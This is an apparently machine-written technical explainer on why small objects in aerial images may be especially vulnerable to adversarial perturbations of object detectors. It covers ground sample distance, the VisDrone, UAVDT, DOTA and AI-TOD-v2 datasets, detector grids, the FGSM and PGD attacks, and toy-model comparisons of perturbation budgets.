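# Why small objects in drone images are especially vulnerable to adversarial perturbations

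## Drone images, object detectors and adversarial perturbations

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score. Drone and satellite operators use detectors to count vehicles, search for missing people and find ships, because they collect far more images than people could look through.

An adversarial perturbation is a slight change to an image's pixels, hardly noticeable to a person, that is chosen to mislead a detector. In a drone image, it may make the detector miss distant cars while still finding near ones. Several experiments find that small objects lose a larger share of their detections than large ones, though not all experiments agree. The usual explanation is that a small object gives the detector few pixels to use, and that even a slight error in locating it is enough to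 spoil the detection. How far this holds depends on what the attacker changes, how the detector works and how researchers count its errors.

### Why objects look small from the air

The basic quantity is the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one image pixel covers. For a camera that points straight down, it follows from similar triangles:

ground sample distance = height × pixel size ÷ focal length

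Pixel size here means the width of one light-sensitive element on the camera's sensor. The DJI Phantom 4 Pro has roughly 2.4 µm pixels and an 8.8 mm lens. At a height of 100 m, each pixel covers 2.7 cm of ground, so a 4.5 m car is about 165 pixels long in the image.

The car covers some 11,000 pixels in the original image, which would be plenty, but many detectors first shrink the image to a fixed size, commonly 640 pixels wide. If the original is 5,472 pixels wide, this divides every length by about 8.5, leaving the car about 19 pixels long and 8 wide, or about 150 pixels in area. If the drone flies twice as high, at 200 m, the car is about 10 pixels long and 4 wide after shrinking, and covers fewer than 40 pixels.

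When the camera tilts towards the horizon, an object's size in the image depends on its distance along the line of sight rather than on the drone's height, so a single image can contain large cars in the foreground and tiny ones in the background. In satellite images, every car is small. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021), which presents the DOTA dataset, gives ground sample distances of 0.81 m and 0.72 m for its two satellite sources, compared with 0.1 m for its images from aircraft. A car is therefore about six pixels long in the satellite images, even before any downscaling.

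The number of pixels a car has depends partly on the operator as well as the optics, because an operator can avoid the shrinking by cutting the image into tiles and running the detector on each. The DOTA researchers did this for their own tests, with overlapping tiles of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. *A Review of Vision-based Vehicle Detection for UAV-based Traffic Monitoring* (Ye and Kyrkou, 2026) cites gains in detection accuracy of up to 14.5 per cent on aerial datasets from one such method. But tiling takes more computation. An image of 5,472 × 3,648 pixels needs 54 tiles of 640 × 640 even without overlap, so the detector has to run 54 times instead of once. Computing power can be limited on an aircraft, as it was for the system in *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (Le Jeune, 2023), which had to process images of more than 100 megapixels in real time.

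### The datasets and their object sizes

Researchers usually use the COCO benchmark's size categories. COCO is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, with 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014, *Microsoft COCO*). An object is small if it covers fewer than 1,024 pixels (32 × 32), medium if it covers up to 9,216 (96 × 96), and large if it covers more (*Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*). The car from the example is large in the original image and small in the shrunken one, so any statement about small objects needs to specify the image resolution.

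Four aerial datasets come up again and again in work on small objects.

VisDrone is a general collection of drone footage. *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes its 10,209 still images and 263 video clips, taken with consumer drones across 14 Chinese cities, in urban and rural areas and in varied weather. Annotators drew more than 2.5 million boxes around people and vehicles in ten categories.

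UAVDT, introduced in *The Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Benchmark* (Du, Qi and colleagues, 2018), contains only road traffic. It has 100 sequences selected from over ten hours of video, with 0.84 million vehicle boxes labelled across about 80,000 frames. Flying heights are recorded in three bands: 10 to 30 m, 30 to 70 m, and above 70 m. In one extreme case from the lowest band, a vehicle fills 22.6 per cent of the frame, while most of the tiny objects in the highest band fill about 0.005 per cent. In a frame of 1,080 × 540 pixels, that is about 29 pixels, or a square a little over five pixels on a side. The annotators marked regions with too little resolution as areas to ignore, so even smaller vehicles do not count in the evaluation.

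DOTA 2.0 combines images from Google Earth, two Chinese satellite series and aircraft over Rotterdam. It has 18 classes, from helipads to airports, but 69 per cent of its objects are small vehicles.

The fourth, AI-TOD-v2, consists of 800 × 800 pixel images from existing aerial collections, including VisDrone and DOTA, with an emphasis on tiny objects. In *Detecting tiny objects in aerial images*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) made it by relabelling an earlier version. It has 52,133 more boxes than the earlier version, or 7 per cent of the new total, which shows that trained people also overlook objects of this size.

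| Dataset | Images | Labelled objects | Mean object size | Share of smaller objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 328,000 | 2.5 million | 99.5 pixels | 43% are 10–50 pixels high |
| DOTA-v2.0 | 11,268 | 1,793,658 | – | 77% are 10–50 pixels high |
| VisDrone (still images) | 10,209 | about 542,000 | 35.8 pixels | at least 53% are under 32 × 32 pixels |
| AI-TOD-v2 | 28,036 | 752,754 | 12.7 pixels | 98% are under 32 × 32 pixels |

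The fourth column gives size as the side of a square with the same area as the object. The COCO mean comes from *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (2021), and the other two means come from Xu and colleagues. The DOTA researchers compared their dataset with COCO by object height and set the upper limit for "small" at 50 pixels, so their two percentages do not match the COCO size classes. In *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022), Cheng, Yuan and colleagues counted about 285,000 small objects in the VisDrone images with public labels. That is more than half of the objects in all of VisDrone's still images, including those without public labels.

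The VisDrone mean is misleading on its own because a minority of near objects pull it above the 32-pixel line, although most objects lie below it. The standard deviation, 32.8 pixels, is almost as large as the mean. Sizes vary much less in AI-TOD-v2, where nearly three quarters of the objects measure 8 to 16 pixels. The median is about 12 pixels in 500 test scenes that *TOGBench* (2026) uses as a benchmark for generated aerial images. VisDrone has small and large objects under the same camera, often in the same image, so a researcher can attack the image once and compare the two. AI-TOD-v2 has almost nothing larger than 32 pixels, so a successful attack there can show that tiny objects are vulnerable, but not that they are more vulnerable than large ones.

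### From pixels to boxes

Ye and Kyrkou divide detectors into a backbone, a neck and a head. The backbone is a stack of layers, each of which computes new values from small neighbourhoods of the previous layer. Some layers also halve the resolution. In a typical detector, three halvings turn an image of 640 × 640 pixels into a grid of 80 × 80 feature cells. Each cell corresponds to a block of 8 × 8 input pixels and holds a list of numbers that describe what is there. The distance in input pixels between neighbouring cells is the stride, here 8. A fourth and a fifth halving give grids of 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, with strides of 16 and 32.

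The receptive field of a feature cell is the set of input pixels that can influence it, and it covers many more pixels than the cell's own block. One layer of 3 × 3 filters gives each position a receptive field of 9 pixels, two layers give 25 and three give 49. Each time the network halves the resolution, further layers widen the field twice as fast. For a cell on a small car, the field includes the road, the car's shadow and perhaps the cars next to it. This context can help the detector, since a faint blob on a road is more likely to be a car than the same blob on a roof. But it also lets an attacker influence the cell by changing pixels outside the car.

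The neck merges the grids, giving the fine grid some of the information that the coarse grids have computed over wider areas. The head then turns each cell into one or more candidate boxes, each with a position, width, height, and a confidence for each class. With one candidate per cell, the three grids produce 8,400 candidates per image, nearly all on empty background.

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) groups detectors by their number of stages and by whether they start from anchor boxes, which are preset rectangles of several shapes that the detector adjusts to fit objects. A one-stage detector such as SSD or YOLO predicts boxes and classes directly. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain something, then classifies each region and refines its box.

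Two filters reduce the thousands of candidates to a usable list. The first is a confidence threshold. Say that it stands at 0.25 and that four candidates surround one car, with confidences of 0.70, 0.62, 0.41 and 0.12. The last one drops out. The best has a margin of 0.45, which is how far its confidence lies above the threshold. The second filter, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates: it keeps the most confident box, deletes the others of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with what is left. One box remains for the car. For the car to vanish, an attacker has to push all three of the surviving candidates below 0.25, because when only the best one falls, the next best takes its place. (Some newer detectors, such as DETR, learn to produce one box per object and do without this second filter.)

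### Scoring a detector

To decide whether a predicted box counts as correct, researchers compare it with the box that an annotator drew. The measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area shared by both boxes ÷ area covered by the two together

It runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical ones. If the true box is 20 × 10 pixels and the prediction has the right size but sits 5 pixels too far along the long side, the boxes share 150 pixels and together cover 250, so the IoU is 0.6. That passes a limit of 0.5 and fails one of 0.75. (On a box ten times as long the same shift would hardly register.)

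A prediction with the right class and enough IoU is a true positive, any other prediction is a false positive, and an object without a matching prediction is a miss. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector finds. If an image shows ten cars and the detector returns eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number by averaging precision over all levels of recall. The mean AP over classes is mAP, though many papers also call it AP.

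AP also depends on the IoU limit, which differs between benchmarks. COCO averages AP over ten limits from 0.50 to 0.95, and Zhu and colleagues adopted the same rule for VisDrone. Du and colleagues used a single limit of 0.7 for UAVDT, and DOTA follows the older rules of the PASCAL VOC benchmark. An AP of 35 on one dataset and 50 on another is therefore weak evidence that the first is harder.

Performance on different object sizes can be compared fairly within a single benchmark, and there detectors do worse on small objects even without an attack. Cheng and colleagues cite DyHead, a leading detector when they wrote in 2022, which scored 28.3 on small objects in COCO, 50.3 on medium ones and 57.5 on large ones. Any damage from an attack comes on top of this gap.

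### Adversarial perturbations

In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, an attacker replaces the image x with x′ = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. A budget ε limits how far x′ may be from x. The simplest budget, L∞, caps the change to any single pixel value. Other budgets limit the total change over the image, or confine the changes to a patch whose pixels can change by any amount.

To find a good δ, the attacker turns the detector's training procedure around. Training adjusts the model so as to lower a loss L, a number that grows with the detector's errors. For a detector, L adds up errors of class, errors of position and size, and errors about whether a box contains an object at all. The attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image so as to raise L. The quickest way is the one-step gradient-sign method (FGSM):

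x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct boxes and classes, and ∇ₓL is the gradient, which has one entry per pixel value giving how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero entry moves by the full ε. If the loss were linear, it would rise by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and no other perturbation within the same cap could raise it more. A colour image of 640 × 640 pixels has more than 1.2 million pixel values, so changes that are negligible individually can add up to a large effect. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an ε of 8 is about 3 per cent of the range.

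Most of that change falls on background. Labelled objects cover only 1.6 per cent of the pixels in DOTA-v2.0, and 0.3 per cent in its satellite images. Some of the change to the background still matters, because background inside a receptive field also affects the result.

The loss is not in fact linear, and a direction that is right for the first small step may be wrong by the end of a large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and computes the gradient anew each time:

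xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, Π moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 255, back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8, α = 2 and ten steps, a pixel value that starts at 120 can rise and fall but must end between 112 and 128. PGD usually does more damage than the one-step method under the same budget, though it takes ten times the computation in this example. Withstanding only the one-step attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

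Both formulas use the gradient, so computing them requires access to the model. An attack computed with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. In a transfer attack, an attacker without that knowledge computes the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the real one. This may work because detectors with similar designs may share weaknesses, and the attacker can improve the odds by raising the losses of several substitutes at once. Nguyen and colleagues still rate attacks without knowledge of the model as the hardest to carry out well. White-box results are best read as what an unusually well-informed attacker could achieve.

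To change every pixel, an attacker needs access to the image between the camera and the detector, for instance in storage or on a data link. An attacker on the ground can only change the scene, for instance with a printed patch on a car roof, and the patch has to keep working as light, angle and distance change.

Attacks also differ in the error they are meant to cause. A vanishing attack lowers the confidence of an object's candidate boxes until the detector discards them, or shrinks the boxes until they no longer match the object. An attack can also invent objects by raising the confidence of candidates on empty background. Enough invented boxes can slow a detector down, because non-maximum suppression has to process all of them. A mislabelling attack leaves the box in place but changes its class, for example from truck to bus. AP falls in each case, but for different reasons. A vanished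 car lowers recall, and an invented one lowers precision if its confidence is high enough to rank it among the real detections. A mislabelled truck does both, since it counts as a miss for trucks and a false positive for buses. A fall in AP on small objects therefore does not prove that they vanished, which has to be checked using recall or the detections themselves.

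## What "the same perturbation" means for objects of different sizes

The usual explanation for the weakness of small objects has three steps:

1. A small object gives the detector less evidence than a large one.
2. The perturbation does not shrink with the object.
3. The perturbation therefore has a proportionally larger effect on the small object.

Of two similar cars, the more distant one covers fewer pixels, and the detector has only those pixels and their surroundings to work with. Whether the perturbation also shrinks with the object depends on what the attacker's budget limits. An attacker who may change every pixel value by up to 8 levels can make a much larger total change to a bus than to a pedestrian, because the bus has more pixels. An attacker who may paste in one sticker of 20 × 20 pixels has no such advantage with the bus. Both could be called "the same perturbation", but the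 conclusion that small objects are more vulnerable follows only for the sticker.

### A toy detector

A toy model makes the difference easy to see. It is only an illustration, since real detectors do far more than add up pixels. Take a greyscale image with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an object of n pixels, each brighter than the background by a contrast m. The detector multiplies each pixel's contrast by a weight v and adds up the results:

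clean score = n · m · v

The small object measures 16 × 16 pixels, so n = 256. The large one measures 128 × 128, so n = 16,384. Both have a contrast of m = 0.2, which is 51 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. The large object has 64 times as many pixels, so it scores 64 times as high. The argument depends on the fraction of the clean score that the attacker removes. If the attacker targets one object at a time, v cancels out of that fraction, so it doesn't matter that a real detector puts both objects on the same confidence scale.

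### Limits on each pixel and on the total

With an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker can darken every pixel of the object by ε. The score falls by nεv, so the fraction lost is

nεv ÷ nmv = ε/m

The proportional loss in score doesn't depend on the object's size. With ε = 8/255, both objects lose about 16 per cent of their score. The total change to the small object is 1/64 of the change to the large one, but the small object also has only 1/64 of the evidence. Because the perturbation shrinks with the object here, the three-step argument fails. This kind of budget is common. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used an L∞ limit of 10/255 to compare attacks on detectors.

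An L2 budget ρ limits the square root of the summed squared changes. The attacker does best by spreading it evenly over the object, which changes each pixel by ρ/√n. The score then falls by ρv√n, and the fraction lost is

ρv√n ÷ nmv = ρ/(m√n)

With ρ = 1, the small object loses 31 per cent of its score and the large one loses 4 per cent, a ratio of about 8.

Erasing an object by removing all of its contrast takes a perturbation of L2 size ρ = m√n, which is 3.2 for the small object and 25.6 for the large one. Because the squared changes add up, a perturbation just large enough to erase one large object could instead erase 64 small ones. An L∞ attack that changes all 409,600 pixels of a 640 × 640 image by 8/255 has an L2 size of about 20. If the attacker could concentrate a perturbation of that size on chosen objects, it would be enough to erase 39 small objects but not quite enough to erase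 one large one.

However, people can't see an object without contrast either. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out that in any image dataset with small objects, a perturbation of small L2 size is enough to occlude one, which changes what the image shows. A detector that then reports nothing is correct. So small objects seem more vulnerable under a fixed L2 budget partly because the budget is large enough to hide them.

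One remedy is to let the budget grow with the number of pixels. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) sets the L2 budget for an image with d input values at ε√d, which keeps the average signal-to-noise ratio constant. If the budget for a single object follows the same rule, with ρ = ε√n, the fraction lost is again ε/m and the factor of 8 disappears.

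The weights do matter when an attacker divides one L2 budget between both objects. The best division changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. If all pixels have the same weight, they change equally and both objects lose the same fraction of their scores. If the detector instead gives both objects the same clean score, each pixel of the small one has 64 times the weight. The attacker then changes those pixels 64 times as much, and the small object loses 64 times the fraction that the large one does.

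### Patches

A patch attacker changes k pixels of the object by a larger amount A and leaves the rest unchanged. The fraction of the score lost is kA/(nm). A patch of 8 × 8 pixels, each changed by 0.5, removes 63 per cent of the small object's score and 1 per cent of the large object's, a ratio of 64.

The patch is strong because A is large. If the attacker could change the same 64 pixels by only 8/255, the small object would lose 4 per cent. This fits what Nguyen and colleagues found: an L∞ limit made patch attacks useless, so they exempted patch attacks from the limit.

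The ratio of 64 holds only while the patch fits inside the small object. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on defending against patches, reports that a patch of 32 × 32 pixels in a 416 × 416 image is larger than 44.5 per cent of the objects in COCO. In two example images, the patch completely covers a person and a cow. A patch that covers the whole object needs no adversarial pattern, since a plain grey square would hide the object just as well.

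Many attackers scale the patch to the target instead. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) sets the side of the patch to a constant times the diagonal of the person's bounding box. With a constant of 0.3, the patch covers 18 per cent of any square box, and in the toy model both objects lose 45 per cent of their score. *ColorFD* (2026), an attack on detectors for remote sensing, also gives each target its own patch size. The objects may still differ in a way the toy model ignores, because the patch is 54 pixels wide on the large object but only about 7 on the small one, which leaves little room for a pattern.

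For a printed patch, the budget is a size in metres. If a drone climbs to twice the height, a car and the patch on its roof both shrink to half their length in the image, so the patch still covers the same share of the car. The ratio of 64 applies when the attacker uses the same size of patch on objects that differ in real size, such as a car and a ship with 64 times its area.

### The pixels around the object

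So far only the object's own pixels have counted. In a real detector the receptive field takes in the surroundings as well, and an attack on the whole image changes those too. Suppose that R surrounding pixels also affect the score, each with a weight of cv, where c is less than 1. They have no contrast, so they add nothing to the clean score, but the attacker can change each of them by ε. The fraction lost becomes

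(nεv + Rεcv) ÷ nmv = (ε/m)(1 + cR/n)

With c = 0.1 and R = 4,000, the surroundings have the same total weight as 400 object pixels. That is more pixels than the small object has, but few compared with the large object's 16,384. The small object now loses 40 per cent of its score and the large one still loses 16 per cent, so the small object's loss is two and a half times as large under the same limit on each pixel.

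The three-step argument under an L∞ budget works best here, because the perturbation of the surroundings stays the same size when the object shrinks. Experiments on detectors support the claim that surroundings matter. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) describes patches that fool detectors without touching the object. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2018) found that background changes reduced AP by a larger proportion for small objects than for larger ones.

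Two of the three assumptions behind this result are that R and c are the same for both objects. R may differ, because many detectors find large objects on coarser grids, whose cells have larger receptive fields. If R grew in proportion to n, the difference would vanish. It would also vanish if c varied so that the detector gave the surroundings a fixed share of the total weight, whatever the object's size.

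The third assumption is that the surroundings supply no evidence, but some of a small car's clean score may come from the road around it. If each surrounding pixel supplied evidence in proportion to its weight, as the object's pixels do, the clean score would rise to (n + cR)mv and the fraction lost would fall back to ε/m. Context therefore makes an object more vulnerable only to the extent that the detector responds to changes in the surroundings while drawing little evidence from them.

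### Random noise

Detectors also do worse on small objects under non-adversarial noise. *Robust Onion* (2026) tested detectors that find objects from free-text descriptions and found that they were more robust on larger objects. Under pixelation, the correlation between robustness and the average object size of a class was 0.52 on COCO and 0.45 on a second collection of datasets. The toy model gives a reason for caution in treating this as evidence about adversarial perturbations.

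If each pixel of the object randomly rises or falls by ε, most of the changes cancel out. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n, so the score shifts by about εv√n, which is a fraction ε/(m√n) of the clean score. For ε = 8/255, that is 1 per cent for the small object and 0.1 per cent for the large one. The proportional shift is about eight times as large for the small object, for the same reason that a small opinion poll is less accurate than a large one. A perturbation chosen to lower the score does not cancel out, and reduces both objects' scores by 16 per cent.

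Choosing the perturbation therefore makes it 16 times as strong on the small object and 128 times as strong on the large one. Averaging gives the large object an advantage under random noise, and the attacker removes that advantage. Chosen changes also harm real detectors more than random ones do. When Nguyen and colleagues added random noise of up to 10 levels, Faster R-CNN lost 5.9 per cent of its mAP. It lost 27.7 per cent under an attack with the same limit, which they had computed using Faster R-CNN and one other detector.

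| What changes in the toy model | Lost by the 16 × 16 object | Lost by the 128 × 128 object | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every object pixel, by 8/255 (L∞) | 16% | 16% | 1 |
| One object, with an L2 budget of 1 | 31% | 4% | 8 |
| A patch of 64 pixels, by 0.5 | 63% | 1% | 64 |
| A patch on 18% of the object, by 0.5 | 45% | 45% | 1 |
| Object and 4,000 surrounding pixels, by 8/255 (L∞) | 40% | 16% | 2.5 |
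| Every object pixel, by 8/255 in a random direction | 1% | 0.1% | 8 |

### Why more pixels can also help the attacker

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) began a well-known line of theory about why adversarial perturbations work. It proposed the one-step gradient-sign method and explained its success by the way small changes add up in a nearly linear model. If the maximum change to each input, ε, is fixed, the output moves further with every input added. This seems to imply that large objects, which cover more pixels, are more vulnerable than small ones.

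"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of clean images and 99 per cent of attacked ones, with ε set to a quarter of the pixel range. On this account, an attacker can shift the score 64 times as far on an object with 64 times as many pixels. The same is true in the toy model, but there the clean score also rises 64-fold.

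Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the growth rate to √d, where d is the number of inputs. Before training, engineers usually give a network random weights with a variance of one over the number of inputs, so that signals keep about the same strength from layer to layer. A typical weight is then about 1/√d in size. The attacker's total effect is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries (the gradient's L1 norm), and that sum is about d · 1/√d = √d. The researchers proved that this rate holds at the start of training for a wide class of networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of their design.

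They then checked whether this dependence on size survives training. They enlarged the 32 × 32 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. The largest images have 64 times as many pixels as the originals, the same ratio as between the toy model's two objects, so the theory predicts an eightfold rise in the L1 norm. After ordinary training, the norm grew in line with √d and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same. When they trained the networks on attacked images, the dependence on size weakened and finally disappeared.

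Size makes no difference in the toy model because every pixel of the object adds to the clean score, so that score grows as fast as the amount the attacker can take off it. In a network with random weights, size helps the attacker because the contributions of the clean pixels largely cancel out, while the attacker's changes all push the same way. The toy model would behave similarly if its clean score grew only with the square root of the number of pixels. The large object would then score 8 times as high as the small one instead of 64 times, but an L∞ attack on the object would still lower the score 64 times as much. The large object would therefore lose eight times as large a fraction of its score, the reverse of what the three-step argument concludes.

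Later work has confirmed the effect of image size. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of inputs but kept the content the same. Attacks became easier as resolution rose, across several kinds of network, including some built to be robust. They also found that real images violate an assumption behind many of the theories, because each class occupies a smaller part of the space of possible images as resolution rises. They leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes the effect. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) had already argued that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of inputs.

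Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, offer an explanation more directly relevant to small objects. They distinguish the number of input values from the number of directions in which real images actually vary. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, but by the researchers' estimates they vary locally in only about 9 to 32 directions. Training teaches a network little about the other directions, so an attacker can exploit them. For two-layer networks, the researchers proved that the perturbation needed for an error shrinks as the gap between the two numbers grows. They conclude that raising resolution without adding useful detail makes a model more vulnerable. On this view, a tiny car in the middle of a wide receptive field is vulnerable because the network receives many inputs that carry little information.

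Small images can be easier to attack than large ones if the attacker may alter a fixed number of pixels, but harder if the limit is a fixed percentage. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) proves that, for most images in all but one class, an attacker can change the class by altering a number of pixels proportional to the image's side length. Going by this bound, an image 128 pixels wide needs eight times as many altered pixels as one 16 pixels wide, but they make up one-eighth as large a share of the image.

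### Whole images and objects inside them

Nearly all of this theory concerns classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. To compare large and small inputs, researchers change the number of pixels and keep the content the same. When a drone image contains a near car and a distant one, the number of pixels that can affect each detection may be equal, because cells on the same grid have receptive fields of the same nominal size, but the near car fills more of its receptive field. The growth with √d therefore does not imply that the near car is easier to attack than the distant one.

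The CIFAR-10 experiment bears more directly on the drone operator's choice of whether to enlarge an image before detection. Enlarging gives a small car more pixels but no new detail, much like the copied pixels in that experiment. If the attacker can change the image after this step, enlarging it may give them more inputs to attack. This is only an inference from classifiers, and the better detection of small objects may outweigh any added vulnerability.

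The same problem arises with the work of Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, who limited which inputs the attacker could change. In one experiment they attacked a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on 10,000 photographs, and for each photograph drew the permitted pixel values at random from the 150,528 available. Success depended on a single quantity:

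ε · (dim V ÷ dim X)^(1/q)

Here dim X is the number of input values and dim V is the number that the attacker can change. The exponent 1/q is 1 for an L∞ budget and 1/2 for an L2 budget. The success rate fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10 per cent of the inputs.

Godfrey and colleagues derived the formula from a linear classifier much like the toy detector. A random tenth of the pixels has, on average, a tenth of the total weight. Under an L∞ budget, an attacker who can change only those pixels can therefore move the output a tenth as far, and must increase ε tenfold to compensate.

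Applied naively to objects, the formula overstates how safe small ones are, because an object's pixels are far from a random sample. The detector's confidence in an object depends more on that object's pixels than on most others. In a 640 × 640 image, the toy model's small object covers 0.06 per cent of the pixels and the large one 4 per cent, so by the formula an attacker confined to the small object would need 64 times the ε of one confined to the large object. But if all of the weight lay on the object, confining the attacker to it would not weaken the attack. The effect of confinement depends on the object's share of the weight, which in the toy model with surroundings is 39 per cent for the small object and 98 per cent for the large one. Sparing the background therefore removes more than half of the attack's effect on the small object and almost none of its effect on the large one. Godfrey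 and colleagues note that well-chosen inputs can serve the attacker better than random ones, and that they tested only image classifiers.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) offers a more relevant comparison because it varies the object's share of the input while keeping the input size fixed. It compares whole photographs with crops around the object, all resized to 224 × 224 pixels, under the one-step gradient-sign attack. With ε = 2/255, ResNet-152 correctly classified 10.6 per cent of the crops and 2.4 per cent of the whole photographs. Two other classifiers also did better on crops. This fits the idea that background gives the attacker extra room, but cropping also raised accuracy without an attack by 20 to 30 per cent, so part of the gap existed before the attack.

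A second, more informative experiment in the same work used test images of objects cut out and placed on a dark background. A classifier trained on such images became more robust when the experimenter deleted the part of the perturbation that fell on the background. Changing the background had therefore helped the attacker, even though a plain dark area contains no information about the object. The toy model likewise assumes that the surrounding pixels have nonzero weights but provide no evidence about the object. The experiment does not establish whether a detector's cells behave like this classifier.

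The linear picture is only approximate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks around individual images and found that an attack crosses many separate linear pieces, which contradicts the assumption that a network is linear near its input. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient size predicted vulnerability almost perfectly on CIFAR-10. Both findings can be true if neighbouring pieces have similar enough slopes. The toy model's ratios are best taken as a guide to the direction of an effect under each budget, and the figure of 2.5 depends on invented values of c and R.

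### Where the claim holds

The claim that small objects are affected proportionally more is well supported when the perturbation budget is a fixed total or a fixed area and the attacker can use all of it on one object. But then the claim follows from arithmetic and reveals little about detectors, since a person looking at the image would also lose sight of the small object first.

If an L∞ perturbation is confined to the object, there is no general reason to expect it to affect small objects more, and it may affect them less if the evidence for an object grows more slowly than its number of pixels. If the perturbation covers the whole image, it could plausibly affect small objects more, but only if the detector is more sensitive to the background around a small object than the useful information in that background justifies. Experiments are needed to determine whether real detectors behave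 this way.

A weaker version of the claim can hold even if an attack lowers every confidence by the same proportion, because whether an object is still detected also depends on how far its confidence starts above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and an attack lowers every confidence by 16 per cent. A near car falls from 0.70 to 0.59 and is still detected, while a distant one falls from 0.29 to 0.24 and is not. If small objects tend to start with lower confidence, such an attack will make more of them disappear.

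## How a detector represents an object of a few pixels

The detector's head uses feature cells to make its decision and has no direct access to the pixels. A small object occupies very few of these cells, and whether it starts with lower confidence depends on how much information about it they retain.

### Counting feature cells

An object 16 pixels wide spans 2 × 2 cells on a grid with a stride of 8, but covers only a quarter of one cell on a grid with a stride of 32. An object 128 pixels wide spans 16 × 16 cells on the first grid and 4 × 4 on the second.

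| Object size in pixels | Cells at stride 8 | Cells at stride 16 | Cells at stride 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 256 | 64 | 16 |
| 32 × 32 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 16 × 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 × 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 × 4 (a car from 200 m, after shrinking) | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

These figures are areas, but objects rarely line up with the grid. At a stride of 8, a 16-pixel object usually touches 3 × 3 cells and fills only the middle one, so the other eight cover both object and background. An 8-pixel object usually fills no cell. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a benchmark for spotting drones in thermal images, caps its smallest size class at 8 × 8 pixels because that matches the finest stride in YOLO detectors.

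An object that covers few cells could in principle still be fully preserved, because a cell often holds 256 numbers and a block of 8 × 8 colour pixels contains only 192 values. What the cells keep depends on training. Cheng and colleagues argue that the layers that reduce resolution also filter out weak signals, which nearly wipes out small objects while larger ones survive. Their evidence is indirect. On their benchmark of small objects in driving scenes, they replaced a 50-layer backbone with a 101-layer one in seven detectors. AP fell slightly in four of them and rose by at most 1.1 points in the others. These results are consistent with deeper layers retaining little about small objects, but they don't show where the information is lost.

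### Finer grids for smaller objects

Most modern detectors handle the two objects on different grids, so counting both on the same grid exaggerates the difference between them. In *A Unified Multi-scale Deep Convolutional Neural Network for Fast Object Detection* (2016), each detection layer trains only on objects within a certain range of sizes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the same arrangement, with small anchor boxes on fine grids and large ones on coarse grids. Researchers call this combination of grids a feature pyramid.

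There is a serious objection to the idea that small objects supply less evidence, which is that a detector can represent large and small objects with the same number of grid cells. Suppose it assigns each object to the grid on which the object spans about 4 × 4 cells. An object 128 pixels wide then goes to the grid with a stride of 32, a 64-pixel object to the grid with a stride of 16, and a 32-pixel object to the grid with a stride of 8. All three cover 16 cells, although the largest has 16 times as many pixels as the smallest.

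The scheme stops working below 32 pixels, which happens to be COCO's limit for small objects, because there is no finer grid to move to. A 16-pixel object covers only four cells, an 8-pixel object covers one, and the distant car covers about 0.6 of a cell. Many objects in drone images, and nearly all those in AI-TOD-v2, are smaller than 32 pixels.

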